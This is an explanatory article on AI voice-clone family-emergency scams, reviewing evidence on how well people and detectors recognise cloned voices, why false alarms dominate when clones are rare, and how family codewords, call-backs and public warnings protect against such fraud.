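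Other results are less encouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. In Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI*, a journalist reports that his mother was wrong more often than right when he mixed five cloned paragraphs with seven real ones. One professor and one mother are too few to establish how well relatives do in general, but these results show that people who know a speaker can still fail to tell a clone from the real voice.

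### A poor line and a frightened listener

An ordinary phone call carries only part of the voice, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz on older networks, so it loses some of the detail that might expose a clone. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports on experiments in which listeners understood clones better than the people they copied. On a noisy line, a clone of a relative's voice could therefore be easier to understand than the relative.

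Researchers have imitated distraction and emotion only mildly. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, which didn't generally impair their judgements. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, added background sounds to their clips and showed 47 participants pleasant or unpleasant pictures, which had no overall effect on accuracy. Participants detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance rates, but they had to mark the suspicious parts of each clip, and the researchers scored each fifth of a second separately. Someone who correctly distrusted a whole clip but marked only one moment would therefore have got most of it wrong.

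Doing a memory task or seeing an unpleasant picture is not much like hearing that a kidnapper has your child. An experiment that reproduced that fear would be hard to justify, so the best evidence comes from real calls. Kathie Gross and the father in New Jersey were both certain they had heard their daughters, though the callers used only strangers' voices. Frightened parents may therefore be much worse than volunteers at recognising a voice.

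### Listening for pauses and flat emotion

A common tip is to listen for odd pauses, missing breaths or flat emotion. Earlier speech generators had these faults, and companies have a commercial reason to fix them, because customers dislike them in audiobooks and telephone assistants. Erscoi and Kinnunen note that listeners still rely on these signs, although modern systems no longer reliably produce them.

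Bhatti and colleagues' listeners took "um", pauses and small stumbles as proof that a speaker was human. But the researchers had written these hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the synthetic voices, and a fraudster could script them too. Listeners also assumed that expressive voices were human and flat ones synthetic, so they mistook real people who spoke in a monotone for synthetic voices. Barrington and colleagues' participants often mentioned background noise, but the noise in the clips did not significantly affect their accuracy.

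Even a reliable sign of a cloned voice would be hard to use in a distress call, because a daughter who really has just had a car crash might well pause strangely or sound numb.

Security training didn't help much in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment. Nine of the 22 listeners had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they got an average of about 40% of the 16 clips right, compared with 37.5% for the whole group. But those programmes probably covered suspicious emails rather than voices.

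Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, trained people to tell human voices from AI ones. Thirty young Mandarin speakers judged whether sentences were human or AI, listened to about 12 minutes of labelled speech, and then judged new sentences. For the better clones, their sensitivity to the difference rose from 0.27 to 0.34, which is equivalent to an unbiased listener going from about 55% right to 57%. The change was not statistically significant. After the training, the listeners' brain activity did differ between human and synthetic speech, so longer or better training might work.

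Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. They scored 67% in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 scored 71%. Part of this small gain may not come from practice, because most players stopped early and the ones who stayed may have been better to begin with.

Barrington and colleagues' suggestion to keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions is more promising, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. But a fake kidnapper can prevent such a conversation by letting the "daughter" sob only a few words before he takes over, as Deborah Del Mastro's caller did.

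### How software scores a voice

A detector is a program trained on recordings labelled as real or synthetic. It converts a new recording into measurements and combines them into one score for how synthetic the speech seems. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more clones but also flags more real people.

*FEND* (2026), a study of detection on calls, shows how to set that threshold. The researchers decided what share of real people they were willing to flag, such as 1%, and chose the score that only 1% of human training clips exceeded. When they tested the thresholds on new clips, the actual false-alarm rates came within a percentage point of the 1%, 2% and 5% targets. They didn't try a target below 1% because they had only 1,324 human test clips, so a 0.5% target would have meant counting about six false alarms,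 too few for a reliable estimate.

The best detectors are very accurate on clean recordings. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), of the company Neural Defend, report that the testing company Podonos compared 28 systems in October 2026 on 4,524 English clips, half of them real. Two of Neural Defend's own detectors came first, with three errors each. Neural Defend submitted its detectors' answers, and Podonos scored them against labels it keeps private.

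Elsewhere in the ranking, commercial products flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of the real clips as fake. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, when guessing would give 50%. Selvarajan and colleagues blame outdated training data, since many of these programs were trained on speech from generators built in 2018 or earlier. A detector can learn the faults of the generators in its training data and miss speech from a new generator that doesn't share them. Müller and Choong's own detector was 94.5% accurate overall, but only about 84% on two newer types of synthesis.

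The winning score also may not carry over to phone calls. The real clips came from public collections of speech, which may have been in a detector's training data. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate landline and mobile calls, but had not published results for them by the time of the October ranking.

Telephone compression can remove the traces a detector depends on. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) report that a relatively simple detector's equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when they tested it on compressed speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. A version that used only four measurements was less accurate to begin with, but its error rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%.

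Newer compression methods that use neural networks to shrink speech into very little data cause problems even for otherwise robust detectors, according to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two of these methods mainly made detectors worse at recognising real speech. On a call that used one of them, the detector would be more likely to flag the real daughter's voice as fake.

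### False alarms when one call in 10,000 is cloned

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if cloned voices are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector correctly identifies 95% of cloned voices and 95% of real ones. Out of a million calls, 100 are cloned, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,900 calls, producing 49,995 false alarms. About one alarm in 527 is correct. People who received these warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

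| Detector, per million calls | Clones caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate on clones and real voices | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Catches every clone, flags 0.1% of real voices | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% accurate, used only on suspicious conversations | 86 | 500 | 15% |

The second row applies roughly the best result from Podonos's clean clips to phone calls, which is optimistic. The third row assumes that another program first picks out suspicious calls, selecting 90% of the cloned calls and 1% of the rest. Those two percentages are invented, but they show that a mediocre voice detector can be more useful than an excellent one if it checks only the suspicious calls.

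The share of calls that are cloned is unknown, and one in 10,000 could be far too high. If one call in a million is cloned, even the detector in the second row would give about 1,000 false alarms for each clone it caught.

Correctly detecting a synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud, because clinics and shops also use synthetic voices. Treating a human voice as proof that a call is honest could do more harm. In a family-emergency scam, a detector would correctly classify a "lawyer" speaking in his own voice as human, and the victim might be reassured.

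### Phone warnings based on the conversation

Some phones can detect signs of fraud in what a caller says. Google introduced one such feature, Scam Detection, on its Pixel phones in late 2024. Software on the phone checks the call for patterns such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer, and warns the user during the call. This method doesn't depend on whether the voice is cloned, since a demand for secret bail money is equally suspicious either way.

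*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes judging a conversation on three criteria: whether independent evidence supports the caller's claimed identity or authority, whether the caller contradicts themselves or avoids being checked, and whether they combine pressure tactics such as urgency and secrecy. The paper offers these as ideas to test and hasn't shown that software can use them to separate fraud from ordinary calls.

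Wood and colleagues' software could identify the type of scam from a single utterance, which suggests that scripts are recognisable. But all their recordings were of scam calls, so the result doesn't show how often the software would flag innocent ones. It might flag a call from a daughter who really has crashed her car, because she may also be upset, in a hurry and short of money.

Conversation warnings, like voice detectors, can produce many false alarms for each attack they stop, because attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example with one attack in 10,000 interactions, Ho and colleagues calculate that a system would interrupt 1,000 legitimate conversations for every nine attacks it stops. They also argue that a warning should count as a success only if it prevents the payment, which excludes a correct alert that arrives after the transfer or that the victim ignores.

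Google said in 2025 that its warning feature was off by default and never ran during calls with saved contacts. This protects private conversations and avoids many false alarms, but if extortionists using a cloned voice also spoof a daughter's number, the phone may treat the call as one from a contact and not check it. Google could test whether the warnings reduce losses by turning the feature on for a random group of consenting users and comparing their losses with those of similar users without it.

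### Consent checks at cloning companies

Companies that sell voice cloning could stop some fraud before the call by checking that the person being copied has agreed. For a strong check, the company has that person read a new sentence aloud and compares the voice with the sample. Just having the customer tick a box is a weak check. Most of the companies that Consumer Reports examined lacked even basic safeguards.

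It is easy to clone a voice without the speaker's help. Tang and Groh cloned the voices of their 100 public figures with a commercial service, using interviews and podcasts from YouTube. Their university had approved the work, but the service evidently didn't require a new recording from each speaker. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician was paid $150 to make the fake Biden message, using an ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month.

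Stricter checks would hinder careless fraudsters and might leave account records for the police. But a ring can use free software on its own computer, where no company checks anything. Yang and colleagues made their clones with a free tool that needs little computing power. Companies could put inaudible watermarks in synthetic speech so that phones could recognise it, but Barrington and colleagues point out that scammers would move to services that don't add them. Fraudsters will therefore probably respond to consent checks and watermarks by switching cloning tools, unless the free tools become much worse than the paid ones.

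### How much a familiar voice is worth

The identity experiments make it possible to estimate how much a parent should trust her recognition of a voice. Suppose a mother thinks, before a caller speaks, that the caller is equally likely to be her daughter or an impostor. If an impostor would be a person with a similar voice, thinking she recognises her daughter should make her about 90% sure, using the rates from Barrington and colleagues, or 73% sure, using those from Tang and Groh. If an impostor would use a cloned voice, she should be only about 55% sure with either set of rates, barely more than the 50% she started with. She may recognise the voice better than the listeners in the experiments because she knows her daughter, or worse because she is afraid.

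A voice that sounds wrong is also weak evidence of cloning, since listeners often reject real recordings. Noticing that the voice is wrong may not prevent payment either, since some Japanese parents doubted their "son's" voice and paid anyway. Recognition is therefore too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to pay or hang up. A suspicious voice can still be a useful reason to check, because little is lost by ringing the child's own number if the suspicion is wrong. But a parent who checks only when the voice sounds suspicious will miss the best clones.

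## Family codewords and calling back

A parent can check whether a caller is really her daughter without judging the voice. She can ask for a codeword, a secret word or phrase the family agreed on in advance. Or she can call back by hanging up and ringing her daughter on a number she already has.

### How a codeword check works

A codeword is a password that people say aloud. The BBC (2026) recommends something easy to remember and hard to guess, such as an inside joke. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* advises people to share the word in person and memorise it. Age UK's *AI scams* warns against texting it or putting it online, where a fraudster could find it.

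Whoever is asked for money should ask the caller for the codeword without giving hints. A mother who asks "Is it the one about the dog?" has given away most of the answer. Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* tells people never to prompt a caller with personal details.

The family also has to decide what counts as failing the codeword check and what happens next. The safest rule is to treat any answer except the word as a failure, including silence, a near miss or an excuse. After a failure, nobody pays until someone has reached the relative another way, such as by ringing their usual number, even though a failure doesn't prove fraud.

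The quality of a voice clone doesn't affect the protection a family codeword gives, because fraudsters can't learn the word from recordings if nobody has recorded it. They could use a clone to steal the word, though, by calling a daughter in her mother's voice and asking for it. The daughter can prevent this by giving the word only on calls she has made herself. In a real emergency, she would normally be the one calling.

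*Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) describes a blogger's proposal to replace the word with a changing number. Everyone in the family scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, the kind that generates sign-in codes. Every phone then has the same secret key, which it combines with the time to compute the same six digits, and these change every 30 seconds. On a call, each person reads out half of the digits. A caller who guesses three digits has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and overheard digits soon become useless. But the check fails if the family member doesn't have their phone, and scammers who claim to have kidnapped a daughter or to be a grandson in jail can easily explain why the phone is missing.

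### From school pick-ups to bank campaigns

Families had passwords long before voice cloning. In *Why your family needs a “safe word” now more than ever*, Willis (2025) recalls a childhood rule that anyone other than a parent collecting a child from school had to know the secret word. By 2020, Osaka prefecture (大阪府) in Japan was applying the idea to phone fraud, listing an agreed codeword in a survey as an example of a family precaution.

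CNN (2024) reported that Starling Bank, a British online bank, launched a campaign for "safe phrases" in September 2024. That December, the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) put a secret family word first in its list of tips. It also gives the less reliable advice to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau also recommends a shared passphrase. In August 2026, ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) repeated the advice in its coverage of a US Senate hearing.

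Few families have agreed on a codeword. Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which 81% worried that someone would steal their family's likeness and 18% had created a family codeword. Malwarebytes sells security software, and people who answer online surveys may be more interested in security than most. A New Zealand survey from late 2025 found that only 7% had a codeword, according to Scoop's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour*. In Osaka, 88 of 1,000 people aged 60 or over said they discussed fraud precautions with their family, "such as agreeing a codeword", so at most 8.8% had one. These surveys covered different populations, so they don't show whether codewords are becoming more common.

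### What the evidence can and can't tell us

No study seems to have measured whether families with a codeword lose less money. The closest recent research is *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services. One participant's family had adopted codewords after fake emergency calls targeted older people she knew, but the study didn't test how well they worked.

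*特殊詐欺等被害者25名からのアンケート結果* (2025), a survey by Toyama Prefectural Police, is weak evidence on whether codewords prevent losses. The police recommend a codeword as one preparation against fraud, and they reported that 92% of the 25 victims surveyed had made no preparations. In Osaka, 66% of the older people surveyed took no precautions. The Toyama figure combines victims who hadn't thought about fraud with those who had believed they wouldn't be deceived, and some of the second group may have had a codeword or a call-screening phone.

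A trial of codewords would need to be large because few families lose money this way in any one year. Suppose 1 in 2,000 do, and codewords halve that rate. Researchers would need about 94,000 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every family in the first group agreed on a word and none in the second did. A bank could run such a trial by encouraging a random half of its customers to choose a safe phrase, then comparing the two halves' later losses.

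Until someone does that, the best evidence is indirect and comes from the secret questions that websites use to let people back into their accounts. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It’s no secret*, tested the questions used by four webmail providers. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. Acquaintances whom they wouldn't have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers. People they did trust guessed 28%, according to a press report quoted by Naughton, in *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*

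People forgot more often in real use. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, studied millions of attempts to recover Google accounts and found that 40% of English-speaking US users couldn't recall their answers. Even when the question was as simple as their favourite food, people gave the same answer 74% of the time after a month and 47% after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*.

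A codeword could be easier to remember than the answer to a secret question, because families can practise it, which people rarely do with those answers. It could also be harder, because "What's our word?" doesn't hint at the answer the way "What is your favourite food?" does.

A codeword should be harder to guess if it has nothing to do with the family. Names are a poor choice. Schneier (2010), in *Secret Questions*, quotes research in which an attacker with three guesses at a name could get into about 1 in 84 accounts. Some Google users gave false answers to security questions to make them harder to guess, but so many people chose the same kinds of false answer that they became easier to guess overall. For the same reason, any codeword that a newspaper has printed as an example is probably a bad one.

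In the earlier estimate, a mother who thought a caller equally likely to be her daughter or an impostor with a clone was only about 55% sure it was her daughter after recognising the voice. Suppose instead that she asks for a codeword, which, on these figures, her daughter would remember 80% of the time and an impostor would guess 1 time in 84. If the caller gives the right word, and it hasn't leaked, she should be more than 98% sure that it is her daughter. If the caller gets it wrong or can't answer, she should be about 83% sure that it's an impostor, or 71% if her daughter would forget as often as Google's users did.

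The Surrey commissioner also suggests asking about a shared memory. The parent can make up the question during the call, so nobody could have leaked the answer beforehand, as they could a codeword. But she has to think, while frightened, of something that isn't online, and many of the memories that come to mind first, such as holidays, weddings and pets, are ones families post about. Her daughter may also remember the event differently.

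### Calling back

Calling the daughter back on her usual number helps check whether she made the call. Even if a scammer spoofs her number, calls to it still go to her phone. To answer them, the scammer would have to steal the phone or take over the number, which is much harder than making the number appear on caller ID.

| Check | What it tests | How a ring could pass it | Why a real relative might fail it |
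|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | knowing a secret | learning the word | forgetting it |
| Rotating code | having a phone that holds the family's key | copying the key or stealing a phone | losing the phone |
| Personal question | knowing the family's past | finding the answer online | remembering it differently |
| Call-back | answering a known number | taking over the number | not picking up |

The Google study offers some indirect support for calling back. Like a call-back, a code sent by text message tests who has the phone. These codes let people back into their accounts over 80% of the time, while only about 60% of US users could recall their secret answers. But a call-back works only if the daughter picks up, whereas a text can be read later.

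A parent who calls back has to use a number from their own records. Japanese callers posing as sons got around this by saying they had a new phone. The fake policeman interviewed for Ibaraki prefecture gave people a real phone number and told them to check, and they often trusted him. He said he gave up on people who hung up.

Other Japanese cases suggest that fraudsters expect to fail once someone starts checking. In Japan Post Bank's *オレオレ詐欺（キャッシュカード受取型）の犯罪防止事例*, a supposed police officer hung up when a woman said she would ask her local constable about his story. When another woman asked for a police number to call back, the caller told her to dial the emergency number and ended the call. In a survey by Iwate's police (岩手県警察, 2026), one respondent said they knew about fake-police calls but still couldn't tell whether theirs was genuine, so they hung up and rang the police station, which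 told them it was a fraud. The bank chose its cases because nobody lost money, so they can't show how often checking works.

In a larger comparison, Nara's police (奈良県警察, 2023) surveyed 149 victims and 1,472 people who had contacted the police before losing anything. About 93% of the victims had consulted nobody, while 44% of the others had consulted someone. This fits the idea that a second opinion prevents losses, but the comparison is biased because everyone in the second group had chosen to contact the police.

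Aichi's police recommend hanging up whenever a phone call turns to money, even with a family member, and then confirming who called. This is better than checking only suspicious calls, because the best voice clones won't arouse suspicion.

Calling back also works against fake officials, whom a family codeword can't identify. In Britain, people who get a call from someone claiming to be their bank can hang up and dial 159, which connects them to participating banks, according to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*. Staff then tell them whether the call was genuine. Some banks' apps also show customers whether they are really on the phone with the bank.

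### Asking a kidnapper for the word

Both checks are hardest to use in a fake kidnapping, because the caller wants the parent to stay on the line and can refuse to let the "hostage" speak. The BBC describes a mother who heard what sounded like her son John sobbing before a stranger took the phone. Over 20 minutes, the man said he had murdered John's friend and would kill John too unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart car park. John's brother managed to reach John, who was at a football game, just in time.

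Suppose this mother and John had agreed on a codeword. She asks for it, and the man says John is hurt and can't speak, or that she'll hear him scream if she asks again. A caller who doesn't have John has to say something like this, but a real kidnapper might say it too, since he has no reason to cooperate with the check. The missing codeword is therefore almost no evidence either way. The earlier estimate of 83% depends on the daughter being free to answer.

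The mother must now choose between paying and risking her son's life. Even if she sees only a 1% chance that the threat is real and paying would save him, refusing makes sense only if she values his life at less than $750,000. Most parents would pay, and some people would pay under much weaker pressure. In Starling Bank's survey of more than 3,000 British adults, 8% said they would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for, even if the call seemed strange.

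This is why the family has to settle the rule before any call. They might agree that if they don't hear the codeword, nobody pays until someone has tried to reach the supposed hostage. If John has agreed to this, his mother knows that holding off payment is what he asked her to do, even if it risks his life. The rule also gives her something to do besides weigh the caller's threats.

She can follow the rule without hanging up if a second person makes the calls. While the caller talks, she can write a note to someone in the house or text John's brother from another phone. That person can then call John, the friends John is probably with, and finally the police. A 20-minute call leaves time for all of this.

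The second person needs to know their job in advance. Deborah Del Mastro's husband joined her during her five-hour call, and they still paid. The second person also has to get the answer to the person on the phone. The father in New Jersey ignored his wife's calls, so a written message such as "I'm talking to her, she's at college" might have worked better. If the family has a second phone, the brother can call it and put John on.

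A son at a football game may not hear his phone when his mother calls back to check on him. She may take the missed call as evidence that he has been kidnapped, though it isn't. Families can prepare for this by exchanging the numbers of housemates, colleagues and close friends, or by sharing their phones' locations. If nobody can find him, the police are better placed than his mother to deal with a caller who may really be holding him.

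### When the real relative forgets

Forgetting a family codeword affects genuine calls more than fraudulent ones. A mother who can't recall the exact word can still ask for it, and an impostor would still have to give an answer. But a daughter who has just crashed her car may be too shaken to remember it. If the family treats a missing codeword as proof of fraud, her mother would hang up on her when she needed help.

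A forgotten codeword does much less harm if it only leads to another check. The mother can call her daughter back, or look up the number of the hospital or police station herself and ask for her daughter there. The FBI gives similar advice for callers who claim to represent a bank or other organisation. Bail and legal fees can usually wait half an hour while she checks. If the caller describes immediate danger, a parent should ring the emergency services straight away, since sending help to someone who turns out to be safe does little harm, and the codeword is needed only before sending money.

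Families are less likely to forget a codeword if they write it down, but a written word is easier to steal. Cybercrime Magazine's *Deepfakes And Vishing Scams* (2026) recommends storing it in an encrypted password manager. That would keep it out of a hacked email account, but a frightened grandfather may struggle to open the app during a call. A slip of paper in a drawer is probably safer for him because a caller in another country can't read it, although anyone who visits the house can. STV News' *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* points out that someone may have compromised a safe word. A family needs a new one if they have said the word to a suspicious caller or told it to a lawyer or a former partner.

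People living with dementia may forget the codeword, forget that one exists, or tell it to anyone who asks kindly. Recall figures from people recovering email accounts are a poor guide to their memory. A simpler instruction may work better, such as a card by the phone that says "Money? Hang up and ring Anna". But the person still has to notice the card and follow it while a caller tells them not to. As their memory gets worse, relatives will have to rely more on controls that require nothing from the person, such as a phone that accepts calls only from known numbers or a limit on withdrawals.

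### Which households these checks can protect

Codewords and call-backs suit families who speak often, have several phones between them and will practise what to do. They may be especially useful to blind people, who can't check a caller's face on video. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* feared that, for people like her, voice might be the channel most vulnerable to AI.

The codeword can also protect against a scammer who never puts the relative on the line. If a caller says he is the lawyer for a grandson in jail, the grandparent can ask him to get the word from his client. A real lawyer could do that, though perhaps not immediately. If the caller makes an excuse, as an impostor would have to, the grandparent should call the grandson or his parents, even if the caller says a gag order forbids it.

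People who live alone have nobody to hand a note to while the caller keeps them talking, and 41.6% of the victims in Nara's survey lived alone. They can text someone from the same phone if they know how to do it during a call. Otherwise, they have to hang up on someone who threatens to kill their child if they do. Agreeing on the rule beforehand may make that possible for some of them, but nobody has measured how many would hang up.

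## Public warnings and training

Calling back protects only people who know to do it. Police, banks and consumer groups try to teach the rule through public warnings. A warning can make the script familiar, so that a grandmother who hears about a car crash and a gag order recognises the story. It can also give her something to do, such as hanging up and ringing her grandson. But it helps only if she remembers it while the caller is frightening her, or if it interrupts her fear.

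Mass campaigns show everybody the same message, on television, on posters or in a banking app. Training holds one person's attention for at least a few minutes. Other warnings appear during the call or the payment. Most of the controlled experiments tested training, which few people get. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) reports that 55% of survey respondents had learned about scams from news stories and only 4% from a meeting or seminar.

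### Warning people, then trying to scam them

In an experiment that Scheibe and colleagues published in 2014, elderly volunteers phoned people who had already fallen for telemarketing scams and warned some about one scam and some about another. Two or four weeks later, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, a researcher called with a mock scam, saying that the person qualified for a federal grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. People who accepted didn't have to pay during the call, but agreed to receive a package with an invoice. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, report that the sample was 895 people and that the volunteers asked a comparison group about television instead.

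Both warnings reduced the number of people who accepted without reservation. People warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different one more often accepted but voiced doubts. The warning about a different scam therefore helped mainly by making people suspicious. Suspicion may not be enough to protect them, and the experiment can't show how many of the doubters would have paid the invoice.

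The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still had an effect after four. People may forget the details of a script sooner than the general idea that callers lie. But each combination of warning and delay included only about 150 of the 895 people, so part of this result could be due to chance.

By 2003, the AARP Foundation had tried something similar with 119 people whose names were on call sheets that the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Those who heard a warning from a volunteer were less likely to fall for a fraudulent sales pitch within five days than those who talked with one about television. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by a committee of officials, companies and academics, cites AARP research in which people who had made up their own plan for ending a sales call resisted a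 later pitch better. Telling people to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door whenever the phone rang didn't help.

### How fast the lesson fades

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested brief training on 1,976 American adults. A random third watched a three-minute video about the tactics of investment fraudsters, another third read the same information, and the rest got no training. Everyone then rated three investment offers, two of them fraudulent, from 1 (not at all likely to invest) to 10. The untrained group rated the fraudulent offers 5.41 on average, compared with 3.21 for the video group and 3.03 for the text group.

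Six months later, the averages were 5.8 for the untrained group, 5.7 for the video and 5.6 for the text, so the benefit was almost gone. The half of the trained participants who had received a reminder after three months averaged 5.2, an effect about a quarter the size of the original. Even they found the frauds more attractive than the genuine offers, which they rated at 4.6.

The table combines these results with two others from the FTC's review.

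| Training or warning | Test | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's call about telemarketing fraud | fraudulent sales call | up to 5 days | fewer people fell for it |
| Volunteer's call about the same scam | mock grant scam | 2 weeks | fewer unreserved acceptances |
| Volunteer's call about the same scam | mock grant scam | 4 weeks | no effect |
| Volunteer's call about a different scam | mock grant scam | 4 weeks | fewer unreserved acceptances |
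| Leaflet on fake technical support | staged technical-support scam | 2 weeks | no effect |
| Online video or text | written investment offers | none | interest in frauds down about 40% |
| Online video or text, no reminder | written investment offers | 6 months | no effect |
| Online video or text, reminder at 3 months | written investment offers | 6 months | interest in frauds down 9.5% |
| In-person security tutorial | phishing emails | 6 months | no effect |

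A family may go years between fraud calls, so a warning whose effect lasts a few weeks will usually have worn off before the next call. Regular reminders should help, though the experiments don't show how often people need them.

Training can also backfire. Six months after reading the text, without a reminder in between, the third of participants with the lowest cognitive test scores rated their chance of losing money on the frauds lower than similar untrained people rated theirs. The difference of 5.9 percentage points may be due to chance, because Burke and colleagues compared several subgroups. But the FTC's review cites another experiment in which older adults came to remember a repeated false claim as true. The committee therefore suggests stating the truth ("the government will never tell you to buy gift cards") instead of repeating the scammer's story.

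### Remembering a warning while afraid

Burke and colleagues' participants read the offers at leisure and had no money at stake. Someone who hears a child crying on the phone has much less chance to think. In *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) warned some participants about manipulation, then showed everyone a made-up advertisement. The warning made the advertisement seem more manipulative to participants who were thinking its content through, but not to those responding to its surface appeal. The researchers argue that emotional appeals work partly by keeping people from remembering the warning.

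Many victims are also under stress before the call. *A MOMENT'S NOTICE* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022), a survey for AARP, found that people who had lost money to a scam reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for people who had encountered a scam but lost no money. The fraud itself may have caused some of those events. Still, a campaign that tests well on relaxed volunteers may do worse among the people who most need it.

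People often ignore warnings even when they see them at the moment of decision and don't have to remember them for months. In the leaflet experiment, participants also received an ID holder with a warning on it. More than half still complied when the staged scam required them to enter a number from the back of that ID. In another experiment cited in the FTC's review, a friendly researcher asked shoppers to fill in a questionnaire. A warning on every page against sharing personal or bank information didn't significantly reduce the number who gave their bank account number.

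*Mental States*, an interview study with fraud victims, helps explain why. About 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform while they were paying, and 35% had skipped it. Some thought it was a general notice or a system fault, and about 12% asked the scammer what it meant. The percentages fit a sample of only 17, in which case two people asked the scammer. The study interviewed only victims, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped because of a warning.

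In an experiment on a real payment platform, people were less likely to ignore a warning if it seemed to concern their own transaction than if it was generic. A warning about distress calls could include the question "Is someone on the phone telling you a relative is in trouble?" But a caller who knows the question can prepare the victim for it, as callers posing as sons in Japan did for questions from bank staff.

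### People who stopped before paying

DeLiema and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam, and compared those who lost money with those who didn't. The survey was a joint project of the foundation of FINRA (the US brokerage regulator), the Better Business Bureau and Stanford. Of the respondents, 47% had refused to engage with the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money.

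Among people who had already heard of the scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the others, but the kind of scam may explain much of this gap. Only 3% of those who reported the fake tax call lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported online purchase scams, and the tax call had been in the news for years. People who had "heard of the scam" were therefore probably more likely to have received a call that few people fell for anyway. A fairer comparison would be between people who had and hadn't heard of the scam but had all received the same call. *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (2026) similarly links mentioning threat-based scams to a lower likelihood of losing money, but it can't show that knowing about them protected people.

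About 71% of people who engaged with a scammer but escaped credited a feeling that something wasn't right, while only 12% had known about that type of scam. A perfect imitation of a daughter's voice could remove one source of that feeling, though the demand for secrecy would still seem strange.

The evidence on whether interruption by another person prevents losses is ambiguous. A fifth of people who engaged with a scammer said that an organisation, such as a bank or shop, had stepped in or tried to, and 51% of this group avoided losing money. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but the share among everyone who engaged was higher, at 57%. The comparison is biased against intervention, because staff usually step in when a customer is about to pay, and by then many of the more sceptical people have already hung up.

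People who didn't discuss the offer with anyone while it was happening were also more likely to lose money, as were those who had nobody to discuss it with. Talking to a friend may have protected some people, but others may have asked a friend because they were already suspicious. The higher losses among people who had nobody to ask are better evidence that talking to someone helps, since these people didn't choose to stay silent, although they may have differed in other ways, such as being poorer or lonelier.

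### Whether campaigns reduce losses

In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking system to warn customers over 40 that criminals were calling people and pretending to be the bank, the tax authorities or the police. It told customers to hang up and call the bank if a caller asked for personal information or a login code. Jensen and colleagues compared fraud among customers who did and didn't get the message, over the six months before and after it. They also compared customers on either side of the age limit. Neither comparison showed a significant effect.

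The researchers conclude that such campaigns have little effect, but the study is too small to establish that. It included 247 fraud cases, 149 of them phishing by phone. The averages in the paper imply that cases rose from about 83 to 116 in the group that got the message, and from about 19 to 29 in the other group. With so few cases, the margin of error extends from a cut in fraud of about half to an increase of about 70%. A reduction of a fifth would be very useful for such a cheap measure, and this study could easily have missed it. The researchers also could not tell who had opened the message.

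National campaigns are harder to evaluate because they have no obvious comparison group. Jensen and colleagues describe a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that used radio, television, 2,600 posters and 282,000 flyers. Its evaluation found that public awareness and reporting had increased, but did little to test whether fraud had fallen. Increased reporting can also hide a fall in fraud. If losses fall by 10% but victims report a 20% larger share of them, reported losses rise by 8%. Fraud fell sharply in Japan in 2009, but police used several measures at once, so the fall doesn't show whether public warnings worked.

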